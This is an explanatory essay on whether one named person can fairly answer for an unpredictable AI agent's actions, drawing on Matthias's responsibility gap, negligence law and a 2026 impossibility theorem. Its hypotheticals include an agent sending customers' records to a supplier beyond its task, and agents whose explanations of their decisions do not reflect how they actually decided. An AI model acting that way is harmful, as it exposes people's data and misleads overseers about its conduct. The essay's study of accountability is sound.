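# Whether one person can be accountable for an AI agent whose actions cannot be predicted

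## The objection, the reply and what accountability requires

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out the steps itself, using tools such as email, code or payments. Agents already work in live computer infrastructure, in clinics and on legal documents. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that nobody can simply take back a wrong output in these settings, so someone may want an explanation when an agent does harm. One way to provide for this is to designate an accountable person before the agent starts work, meaning one named human who answers for what it does. People disagree about whether this is fair, because nobody can predict exactly what the agent will do.

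Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 refund requests a month. The retailer is the agent's deployer, the organisation that puts it to work, and a separate developer built it. The agent's goal is to settle each request correctly under the refund policy. It has access to customer records, the payment system and email, but nobody writes out the steps it should take. In *Don't Blame the Bot*, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) describes this as the main change from older software, for which programmers supplied both the goal and the method. The agent then refuses a refund to a customer with a valid claim. The retailer has named its head of refunds as the accountable person, but she did not make or see the decision and could not have predicted it. Is it fair to ask her to answer for it?

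### The two arguments

The case for "no" has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can be accountable for an action only if she could foresee it and control it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control the particular actions of an AI agent.
3. Therefore no single person can be accountable for what an AI agent does.

A good deal of law supports Premise 1. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) says that regulators make firms responsible on the assumption that people inside the firms can predict the risks of their work and put controls in place. It cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the stricter view that accountability is coherent only where one party has the knowledge and the control at the same time. Treating the agent as a hired helper or a machine does not avoid the premise, because legal responsibility for helpers and machines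 also depends on what their user could foresee and what precautions the user took. Andreas Matthias relied on the same premise in the 2004 paper that opened the philosophical debate.

One might reply to premise 2 that employers have always answered for staff whom they could not fully predict. Reed and colleagues think agents are harder to predict than staff. An agent imitates causal reasoning and may confuse a correlation with a cause. Its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to spot. If the head of refunds asks it why it refused the customer, it will produce a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with what led to the refusal. The retailer also lacks knowledge that other firms hold. The developer knows the model's weak points, which the retailer may never hear of, but does not know how the retailer will use the model.

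The argument is valid only if "control" has the same meaning throughout. The head of refunds cannot control the particular refusal, but she can cap the sums that the agent decides alone, cut off its email or switch it off. If that kind of control is enough for premise 1, premise 2 is false. Anyone who makes the objection therefore has to defend a stronger version of premise 1, which requires that the person could have foreseen and controlled the particular act.

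That demanding form is what defenders of the reply deny. Their argument also has premises:

1. Military commanders, bank executives and people who set controlled fires are accountable for outcomes whose particulars they could neither foresee nor control.
2. If their accountability is fair, accountability does not require foresight and control of each particular action.
3. Therefore, if it is fair, the unpredictability of an agent's particular actions does not by itself prevent one person from being accountable for it.

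The reply does not refute the objection's second premise. Medsker and Virmani accept that an agent's actions result from training data, objectives, design choices and live inputs that no individual fully controls. Yet they also insist that when an agent deletes a company's working systems, humans defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. Those could easily be three people at two companies. This shows that human choices contributed to the deletion, but not that any one of the three can answer for all of it.

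The reply's weak point is the word "fair". Armies and banks may name one person because it is convenient, and a custom can be old and unjust. The reply needs an independent reason to think that a person can owe an answer for what she could not foresee. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers one, starting from an objection by the philosopher David Shoemaker. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm only if she had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she was doing. An unforeseeable harm gives her no such opportunity, so she has nothing to answer for. Maximilian Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity but distinguishes two kinds: the chance to act at the moment of harm, and the earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. Taking precautions is already a way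 of responding to the reasons against the harm. The head of refunds had no chance to stop the refusal that night, but she had weeks beforehand to decide which refusals a human should check. She can therefore owe the customer an answer even if her precautions were as good as anyone could expect.

This is a real argument rather than an appeal to custom, but it covers only the types of harm she had some reason to guard against.

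### Two claims about deployment

Much of the practical dispute concerns two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that unpredictability alone does not justify withholding an agent. The second is that an organisation should withhold an agent unless someone with the authority to set its limits, stop it and refuse its deployment is willing to answer for it.

The two claims are compatible because they concern different facts. Unpredictability alone is not a sufficient reason to withhold an agent, but the lack of anyone accountable for it is. If the head of refunds has the authority and accepts the role, the retailer may deploy an agent whose individual decisions nobody can predict, provided there is no other reason against it. If every manager with the power to stop the agent declines to answer for it, the retailer should withhold it, even if the agent is completely predictable.

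The claims would conflict only if an agent's unpredictability guaranteed that nobody could answer for it, which is what the objection concludes. Anyone who accepts both the objection and the restrictive claim has to withhold every agent whose particular actions nobody can foresee or control, which includes almost every agent worth having.

Baum and colleagues in effect hold both claims. They accept that an agent's owner gives up control of particular actions, and they don't see this as a reason against deployment. But if a high-risk agent is built so that nobody can properly set its terms, inspect what it did and revise those terms, they would rather delay deployment than relax the standard. They also warn that documents and inspection schedules can turn into "oversight theatre", so a signature on a form would not satisfy them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a record that is more useful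 than a signature because it names the person who relied on the AI's answer and anyone with the power to reverse that decision, and notes how things turned out. On this view, firms with such records can move quickly because they can defend their decisions.

### What accountability is

So far this report has used "accountable" in its everyday sense. The standard scholarly definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which Mark Bovens was trying to establish whether European Union officials were accountable to anybody. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be one person or a whole body. The actor has to explain what he or she did and show that it was justified. The forum is entitled to question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

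In the refund case, the actor is the head of refunds, and the forum might be the retailer's board, a consumer regulator or a court. She has to give the forum the error figures, the limits she set and her reasons for them, and the forum can tell her that the reasons are poor. If the retailer only published its error figures on a website, that would be transparency. Bovens regards transparency as useful to accountability but not enough for it, because no particular body has to scrutinise the figures. Other scholars had disputed whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still obtain redress, and because forums often approve of what they hear.

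Bovens's definition does not require the actor to have foreseen or controlled the outcome. This does not refute the objection, because Bovens describes when a relationship of accountability exists, and the objection concerns when it is fair. But under the definition, the actor explains her own conduct. For the head of refunds, that conduct consists of approving the agent, setting its limits, watching it and responding to complaints, all of which were under her control.

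Accountability is easily confused with three other notions. One is causing a harm. Suppose the agent refused the refund because a warehouse worker had scanned the returned parcel under the wrong code. The worker helped cause the refusal, but nobody would ask him to answer for the agent.

Another is blameworthiness, which means deserving moral criticism and usually requires some fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, list its traditional conditions as intention, foreseeability and control. The objection's first premise includes two of these, so the objection seems strongest as an argument about blame, which is how Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read Matthias. They add that blame was already hard to assign in bureaucracies and companies, where many people contribute to one result, and that AI has made this harder.

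Baum and colleagues explain how a person can be accountable without being to blame. When the customer demands an answer, the head of refunds may offer a justification, arguing that the limits were right and that a few wrong refusals are acceptable in exchange for quick decisions. Or she may offer an excuse, admitting that the limits were wrong but showing that she could not reasonably have known. If she has neither a sound justification nor a sound excuse, she is open to blame.

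The last is liability, a legal duty to pay or to be punished. The retailer may owe the customer money while its head of refunds owes only an explanation, and where liability is strict, a court does not have to find anyone at fault. Baum and colleagues say explicitly that their account ensures that someone owes an answer but leaves open who must compensate whom.

The two accounts are awkward to combine. Baum and colleagues justify demanding reasons from someone who did nothing wrong, but Bovens makes possible consequences part of accountability, and imposing those on a faultless person needs its own defence. He recognises this problem when he discusses large organisations, where outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or its top official on everyone's behalf, or any member for the whole, or each member for his or her own part. Naming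 one accountable person for an agent is close to the second option. Bovens thinks the fourth is morally the most adequate once a forum starts to impose sanctions, because it fits the penalty to the contribution. Someone who defends naming one person can answer that the consequences should depend on what the account reveals. A faultless manager can fairly be ordered to tighten the agent's limits or suspend it, but dismissing that manager is harder to defend.

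Naming one accountable person does not excuse everyone else. Baum and colleagues hold that assigning more responsibility to one person does not leave less for the others, and that the developer of a defective agent can be fully answerable alongside the person who deployed it.

### Why a person and not the AI

There are reasons to doubt that an agent can be held accountable for its own decisions. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a definition of accountability very like Bovens's and finds that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, discuss its actions with it or sanction it. A customer can type a question to a refund agent, but the reply may bear no relation to how the agent decided. Trent says that a company cannot fire an agent, and that the agent cannot sit before a regulator and explain itself. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, compare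 the accountable role to a company directorship, a status that institutions give to those they expect to be able to perform it. Nobody can sue or imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse, and Nguyen and colleagues do not think that better engineering or regulation will change this.

The writer Andy Masley thinks all of this is backwards. *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* argues that companies can watch software constantly and rewrite or replace it at the first sign of trouble, while treating a person that way would be monstrous. Masley sees punishment as a clumsy way to get better behaviour, and unnecessary for anyone who can get that behaviour directly. One reader replied that "accountable" might instead mean able to explain a decision. A driver's memory of an accident is patchy, the reader argued, but it comes from the mental processes that led to the accident, whereas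 an AI's explanation does not come from the processes that led to its action. Another reader agreed with Masley, arguing that only someone who values punishment for its own sake should mind that software cannot suffer.

Masley is right about a good deal in the case of the refund agent. The retailer can change one set of instructions and alter the handling of all 10,000 requests, which no memo to a room of clerks would achieve. But people still have to notice the wrong refusals, decide that there are too many, pay for the repair and compensate the customers. Masley's own examples depend on people doing this. When a self-driving car kills a cat, the company whose name is on the car gets bad publicity and so has a reason to reprogram it. Masley shows that nobody needs to punish the agent, but he doesn't show that nobody needs to answer for it. If anything, his argument leaves the head of refunds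 with less excuse for a fault that she knew about and did not fix.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers a harder case than the retailer's agent, whose owner is easy to find. When an agent's owner has died or has hidden behind anonymous companies, the paper suggests that it may be prudent to give the agent itself legal personhood, because a search for a responsible human could be futile.

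### Three grades of unpredictability

"Nobody can predict what it will do" may describe three kinds of ignorance, and what the head of refunds can fairly answer for depends heavily on which one applies.

The mildest case is an unknown instance, where she knows the failure rate but not which action will fail. If earlier checks put the agent's error rate at 0.2%, 10,000 decisions a month will include about 20 wrong refunds, and between 11 and 29 in most months if the errors are independent. Rechecking a random 500 decisions would find only about one of them. But she can budget for 20 errors, give customers a quick way to appeal and compare the error rate with her clerks' previous rate. The objection's second premise is true here but hardly matters, because the rate is all she needs to decide responsibly.

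With an unknown rate, she knows the kind of failure but not how often it will occur. Suppose the agent is new, and the retailer has tried it on 300 old requests without a single error. Surgeons face the same problem when a complication has not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for estimating the risk: after *n* operations without the complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For the agent's 300 trials without an error, the limit is 1%, which would mean 100 wrong refunds a month.

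The rule follows from the chance of 300 trials with no error, which is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ if the true error rate is *p*. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0099, so any higher rate would have produced at least one error in more than 95% of such test runs. (The 3 in the formula is roughly the natural logarithm of 20, and 5% is one in 20.) But an agent with an error rate of 0.2% would still get through 300 trials without a mistake about 55% of the time. The retailer needs 1,500 error-free trials to lower the upper limit to 0.2%, and 30,000, or three months of real requests, to lower it to one error a month.

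Even these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble future requests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical bounds on agents' behavior in multi-step tasks, warns that people may misuse such bounds as unconditional safety claims, when the bounds depend on assumptions that audits do not test. The retailer's old requests came from customers writing to human clerks. Once customers discover which phrases work on the agent, the 1% limit may no longer hold. The head of refunds cannot foresee the rate, but she can limit how many customers are affected while she finds it out, for instance by starting the agent on 500 requests a month and having staff review every one.

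The most severe grade of unpredictability is a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. Suppose the agent is handling a complaint about a faulty kettle. To find out whether the fault is known, it emails the supplier and attaches the records of every customer who bought that kettle. The 300 trials don't help here because the testers counted only wrong refunds. If the agent had sent such an email during a trial but handled the refund correctly, they would have marked the trial as a success.

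The objection is strongest here, though how strong depends on how broadly one describes the failure. Nobody imagined customer records going to a kettle supplier, but leaks of customer data are a familiar harm, and anyone could see that an agent with access to the records and to outgoing email could cause one. The head of refunds could have blocked email to outside addresses without foreseeing this particular leak, so Kiener's point about an earlier opportunity to take precautions applies to her. The example in Baum and colleagues, a confidential draft that leaks by a route nobody had seen before, is similar. Their argument is less helpful when the harm is of a type nobody had in mind. They allow a person to reply that a harm lay outside what her role required her to guard against. If she is right and nobody else's role covers the harm, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that the harm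 seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions.

Commanders, bank executives and people who set controlled fires face these three grades in different mixtures and with different powers. How far any of them resembles the head of refunds depends on four questions:

- What could the person foresee: the particular failure, its rate, its kind, or only that something might go wrong?
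- What authority did the person have to set limits, refuse to go ahead and call a halt?
- To what standard did others hold the person: reasonable care, a list of set duties, or the outcome whatever care he or she had taken?
- What happened after a failure: who demanded an account, who gave one, and what consequences followed for whom?

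## Matthias's argument that nobody can answer for a learning machine

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap". His paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) adopts the condition, from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, that a person is responsible only if she controls her behaviour and its consequences "in a suitable sense". For Matthias this means that she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can decide freely and has suitable alternatives to choose from. The word "particular" matters because he goes on to ask whether anyone could have predicted what a machine did on one occasion, which commits him to the demanding version of the objection's first premise.

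Matthias sees no difficulty with ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and this transfers control from the maker to the user. The user is then responsible for the results as long as the machine behaves as described, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. For a candle, common knowledge of how candles behave takes the place of a manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

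Matthias also doesn't think that every accident needs a culprit. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control, and it falls into a hole because a sandstorm blocks the view and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, adds that a gap exists only where there are "robust intuitions" that someone should bear responsibility. People may feel strongly that someone must answer when a machine injures a child, but few feel this about a lost Mars vehicle.

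### How learning takes control away from the maker

Matthias gives four examples of machines that learn. A Mars rover records how hard each stretch of ground was to cross, uses these records to choose its route and drives into a hole. Its operator gave no such command, and its programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on facts it had gathered on Mars. A lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, who then misses an important meeting. A program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer gives a false alarm. A robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

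Matthias explains why nobody controlled these events by comparing ways of writing software. A programmer who writes every instruction can explain each one, and any error is the programmer's own. The programmer of an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, doesn't decide the order in which the program applies them but can still read the rules and correct a bad one. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights instead of a list of rules. Nobody can interpret these weights directly, so the network's makers have to feed it test cases and watch what it does.

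Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, weakens even this check, because the program may keep learning while in use. The lifts have to keep learning because traffic changes when a week-long conference starts on the 34th floor and changes back when it ends. Since the program learns by trial and error, its maker has to permit errors instead of eliminating them. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program itself. An autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault only long afterwards. Matthias argues that with each of these methods the maker gives up some control, much of which passes to the machine's surroundings.

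The retailer's refund agent has some of these features. It runs on a neural network, and it acts where its developer cannot see it. But if the developer fixes the network's weights before delivery, the agent, unlike the lifts, does not keep learning. The retailer can then test the same network it will use, though not on every message a customer might send.

### The choice between the machines and the gap

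Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept a class of harms for which nobody is responsible. He thinks stopping is unrealistic, because programs simple enough for people to verify cannot handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis, and most citizens would not accept leaving those tasks undone. He argues that human supervision would not help either, because the machine may have more information than its supervisor or work too fast to supervise, like a computer that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. The cancer program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and a place with enough pathologists to check its results would not need it.

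This part of the argument is weak because Matthias offers no evidence about what citizens would accept and treats many separate choices as one. A rural district with no pathologist has a strong reason to use the cancer program, but nobody needs a robot dog that gallops, and the retailer has clerks who can decide refunds. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a "fatalist", meaning someone who regards the gap as new and intractable. The label fits his view that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot close the gap, but he ends by asking for changes in moral practice and law to deal with it.

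Matthias's examples also leave room for accountability. He says that a responsible person is either someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or someone whom others may fairly blame, resent or praise. The cancer program's designer can give a good explanation of his conduct. He knew that the program would make mistakes, and he made it err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. Matthias infers that holding him responsible would be unjust, but the designer can be accountable without being blameworthy. This possibility is easy to miss because Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility, legal responsibility and liability together.

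### Tracing responsibility back to the decision to deploy

Although nobody decided that the dog should hit the child, some critics trace responsibility back to the decision to switch it on, which a person did control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues this with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but he knew that a seizure might come and weighed this against his wish to drive before he got in. According to the chapter, he is responsible because he helped to cause the harm, made a considered decision and knew the relevant risk, and he did not also need control over what happened next. The chapter applies the same reasoning to the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the person who rides in a self-driving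 car.

Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote. He allows that a maker of lifts might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He is right that selling a lift and stranding an executive are different acts. But an accountable person explains her own conduct, so a forum would want to ask the maker about the sale. If there was no safe alternative, she can give that as her answer, but it doesn't excuse her from answering.

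Tracing does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. The epileptic driver looks blameworthy partly because he could have taken a bus. If his doctors had cleared him to drive after ten years without a seizure, the cyclist could still ask why he drove, but the driver would have a good answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it can be fair to blame someone who knowingly deployed an unpredictable system, such as a commander whose system unlawfully kills civilians or a manager who puts an unpredictable car on public roads. They are less sure about developers, who have less power over the decision to deploy. They also propose a "tracing" condition for the design of these systems, which requires that for each relevant action at least one human should know enough about what the system can and cannot do, and should understand and be able to fulfil her role as someone who may have to answer for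 that action. A manager who signed for an agent that nobody had explained to her would not meet this condition.

The Cambridge chapter challenges anyone who disagrees to show what is wrong with the existing practice of holding such people responsible, or why AI is different. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) helps explain why this challenge has not ended the dispute. Some philosophers think that facts about a person, such as what she knew and controlled, make her responsible, and that praise and blame merely track those facts. Others think that the practice of praising and blaming makes people responsible. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who held the second view and also believed in a responsibility gap. Someone who believes in the gap can therefore reply that a practice may be mistaken. Young children, for example, would not become morally responsible just because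 most people began to hold them responsible. The example of the epileptic driver therefore supports the critics only if holding him responsible is fair as well as customary.

The chapter also argues that a responsibility gap, if one existed, might do little harm. A programmer can repair a faulty algorithm without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier even if there is no culprit. These arguments are about punishment because the chapter defines a responsible person as a fair candidate for punishment or reward. Someone may still have to explain why nobody repaired the algorithm sooner.

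### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Tracing works only if the person who made the earlier decision could foresee some of what might follow, and courts have had to decide how much. In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp to explore. It fell into the hole and broke, and the paraffin turned to vapour and exploded. The younger boy was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason.

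In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords reversed the lower courts' decision. Lord Reid called the lamp a known source of danger that had "behaved in an unpredictable way". Burns were a foreseeable result of letting children play with paraffin lamps, so it made no difference that nobody could have foreseen how these burns would come about.

By that standard, Matthias's examples involve kinds of harm that anyone could have named in advance. A toy that runs about a flat may knock over a child, a lift may keep people waiting, a vehicle on rough ground may fall into a hole, and the cancer program may raise false alarms, as its designer expected. Only the instances or, at worst, the rates were unknown. Matthias rejects this reply in another footnote. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help with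 the question of responsibility. But the lack of a guarantee shows only that errors will occur. The building's owner can still decide whether the figure is good enough, and can keep the stairs unlocked as an alternative.

The manhole case is a limited model, though, because the Post Office workers had been careless. Its rule decides how far a careless person's liability extends and does not make a careful person liable. Lord Reid discussed an earlier case in which a man dropped an urn of hot tea and scalded some children. The manageress who had let him bring it in had breached no duty, because she had no reason to expect danger.

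The rule also depends on how one describes the kind of harm. Lord Sorn, one of the Scottish judges, and Lord Jenkins, in the House of Lords, did not disagree about what had happened in the manhole. But Lord Sorn thought the explosion differed in kind from anything foreseeable, while Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and exploding was too fine. Lord Pearce said in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* that a defendant is not liable for an accident of a different type and kind from anything he could have foreseen, but that demanding too much precision would be unfair to the victim, because accidents happen in countless ways.

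### An abundance of responsible people

If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, a great many people may be answerable for it. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He draws on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who takes every reasonable precaution but, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be disrespectful to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with the driver. Kiener infers that the driver owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed.

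Suppose a self-driving car crashes in fog. Carol designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear, and the software misclassified a gap in the fog as a clear road. Dan, the owner, had fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash and had an obligation to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for all of it, not just half. Testers, compliance officers, interface designers and safety consultants may be answerable too.

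*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a real case of this type, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to say who was responsible for what. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap in AI is either this old problem of many hands or a sign that groups can be responsible as groups.

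Kiener argues that when many people are responsible, nobody has the means to hold them all to account, yet singling out some of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Naming one accountable person need not be arbitrary, though. A retailer that names its head of refunds beforehand, because she can set the agent's limits and stop it, has a reason for choosing her, unlike someone who looks for a convenient person to question after a crash. Kiener also suggests that singling someone out is not unjust if that person volunteers to answer, and that it may be right to approach those with more responsibility first. Naming one person can therefore be a fair way to settle who answers first, provided that people can also question the developer if her answers give them reason to.

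Matthias's account does not support naming a figurehead. If a compliance manager played no part in approving or running the agent, giving them a new title does not make them a contributor to its mistakes.

A defender of Matthias might object that none of this addresses his worry about blame, because the lorry driver is not to blame. Kiener replies that a gap requires a need for responsibility as well as a lack of it. Once people reliably answer for harms, anyone who still sees a gap has to explain why blame is needed too. That challenge is reasonable when the harm is a wrong refund. Parents whose child has died may find it much harder to accept, though their wish to blame someone does not make anyone blameworthy.

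### Which gaps a named person could fill

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | What naming one person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Very little, since a title does not create fault |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | Provide an explanation of her decisions, but not of the agent's reasoning |
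| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to a forum | Give the forum someone to question, if suppliers tell her enough |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | Make the duty clear, but not supply the means to fulfil it |

Naming someone may even make the problem of culpability worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who want someone to blame may find a scapegoat, and a named person is an easy one. But a title can set out her duties in advance, so that a forum can recognise neglect of them as a fault.

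Their example of the moral accountability gap is a doctor who uses an AI system for a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient how it reached the result. Similarly, the head of refunds could explain why she trusted the agent with refunds, but not why it refused this one. For public accountability, they cite private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems of some American states. An official accountable for such a system could tell a legislature little unless the contract required the supplier to disclose what went wrong.

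Naming a person helps most with active responsibility, which concerns what people do before any harm occurs. A technology manager may sincerely believe that limiting the harm from her product is not her job, and her employer can correct this by telling her that it is. Being named will not help people who know their duty but lack the training for it or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap but accepts the gaps in accountability and active responsibility. If that is right, a named person with enough authority and support could narrow the remaining gaps.

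### The argument applied to AI agents

Philosophers and lawyers writing in 2026 disagree about how much of Matthias's argument applies to AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it directly, arguing that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an agent does. An agent may be acting simultaneously on its developer's instructions, its user's instructions, text it generated itself and whatever its tools return. This helps explain why agents are hard to predict. But nobody has complete control over an employee or a lorry either, so the lack of it cannot be enough to create a responsibility gap.

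*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage. It argues that AI systems based on optimisation have no standing as moral agents, so they cannot take over any share of human responsibility. It holds designers responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use the system, and operators for checking it. The machine's lack of moral standing does not show that the gap is a mirage, because Matthias's worry was that no human meets the conditions for responsibility, and that could be true even if the machine does not meet them either. The list of human duties is more useful, but it points to three groups of people rather than one person. Reed and colleagues claim more modestly that regulators can still hold firms accountable for their autonomous systems despite the problem of knowledge and control.

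Baum and colleagues revise Matthias's argument more thoroughly. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour and, without anyone noticing, declines so many meetings that a student loses her supervision. They ask whether the head's instructions protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she reviewed the agent's work often enough for the risks involved. Asking whether she foresaw or controlled each refusal would automatically produce a responsibility gap, because she gave up that control when she delegated the work. Whether she is to blame depends on her instructions and review, but she owes the student an answer either way. Baum and colleagues leave aside cases in which several agents interact or several people share the oversight. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a formal version of the argument for collectives of humans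 and agents.

None of the replies to Matthias extends to kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may be a gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Lord Pearce would not have held the Post Office liable for an accident of a wholly different kind from the foreseeable one. Kiener's obligations cover only specific types of harm. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest for unforeseeable kinds of failure, although none of his own examples is of that sort.

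As with the leaked customer records, whether a failure was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly people describe it. If "the agent may do something harmful" counts as foresight, every failure is foreseeable and the accountable person answers for anything. A more reasonable test is whether the description points to a precaution. The Post Office could foresee that children might burn themselves, which was a reason to leave someone on guard. If the head of refunds can foresee only that something may go wrong, she has reason only to keep the agent's access narrow, start with few customers and make sure that she can stop it. She can fairly answer for whether she did those things. If she did them all and the agent still causes a harm that nobody had imagined, she can describe what she did, but nobody can point to a further precaution that she should have taken.

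## A 2026 theorem on dividing responsibility among individuals

Matthias argued that nobody meets the conditions for answering for a learning machine. In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga tried to make a similar argument mathematically. Their paper, *The Accountability Horizon*, sets out four conditions for dividing responsibility fairly among the members of a group. Its main result, the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem, is that no division can meet all four once the group's AI agents are autonomous enough. If this is true of real systems, better audits and records will not help, and naming one accountable person would only hide the problem.

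### The idea without the mathematics

Suppose the retailer adds a second AI agent to check for fraud. The refund agent decides each request, the fraud agent checks the decision, and a clerk reviews the result. The clerk's corrections go back to the refund agent, which uses them in later decisions. The three now form a feedback loop, because each one's actions depend on the other two. After some weeks, the loop settles into a pattern that nobody chose, such as refusing most claims for broken crockery.

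Tibebu and Shemtaga require that all the responsibility for such a habit be assigned to somebody. Each member of the loop can bear only as much as it could have foreseen. If the clerk could have predicted the crockery habit with a probability of 30%, she can bear at most 30% of the responsibility. Suppose the agents' hidden workings limit each of the three members to 30%. Together they can bear at most 90%. Nobody can bear the remaining 10%, because people outside the loop are assumed to have had no effect on the habit.

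### The axioms and the proof

The theorem gives every human and every AI agent in the group a share of responsibility, between 0 and 1, for each type of outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga require the shares to obey four axioms:

1. **Attributability:** anyone with a share above zero had some causal effect on the outcome.
2. **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could predict that type of outcome, given what they did and knew.
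3. **Non-Vacuity:** at least one share reaches a fixed minimum, which may be very small.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

The paper then measures an agent's compound autonomy as the product of its executive autonomy and its epistemic autonomy. Executive autonomy is the proportion of the agent's behaviour that comes from its own policy rather than from what humans would approve. For an agent that uses tools, following instructions counts as approved behaviour and choosing its own tools counts as autonomous behaviour. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the agent's beliefs that nobody else can find out. If 80% of an agent's behaviour comes from its own policy and nobody else can find out 75% of its beliefs, its compound autonomy is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

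Take a loop of *n* members, and let *A* be the lowest compound autonomy among its AI agents. The proof has four steps:

1. Some type of outcome depends only on the members of the loop. By Attributability, everyone outside it has a share of zero.
2. To predict this outcome, a member has to predict the agents, so nobody in the loop can predict it with a probability above 1 − *A*.
3. By the Foreseeability Bound, each share is at most 1 − *A*, and the total is at most *n*(1 − *A*).
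4. By Completeness the total is 1, so *n*(1 − *A*) must be at least 1. This is the same as saying that *A* is at most 1 − 1/*n*.

The theorem applies to any group with at least one feedback loop that contains both humans and AI agents. Let *n* be the size of the smallest such loop, and *A* the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop. If *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, no set of shares satisfies the four axioms for every type of outcome. The proof does not use Non-Vacuity, but it needs three technical assumptions: that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of an approved and an autonomous part, that people can predict an outcome to some degree if and only if they have some effect on it, and that the feedback settles into a single stable state.

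Tibebu and Shemtaga call the threshold the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten.

### The trading example

One of their worked examples is a trading firm with ten traders and compliance officers and eight AI agents. Its smallest mixed loop has three members, so the threshold is 0.667. The lowest compound autonomy is 0.621, which limits each member's share of responsibility to 0.379. The three limits add up to 1.137, just above the 1 that Completeness requires, so Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that the members can together take on all the responsibility. They then raise the agents' autonomy to 0.700. Each limit falls to 0.3 and the total to 0.9, so 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. At an autonomy of 0.940, 82% would belong to nobody.

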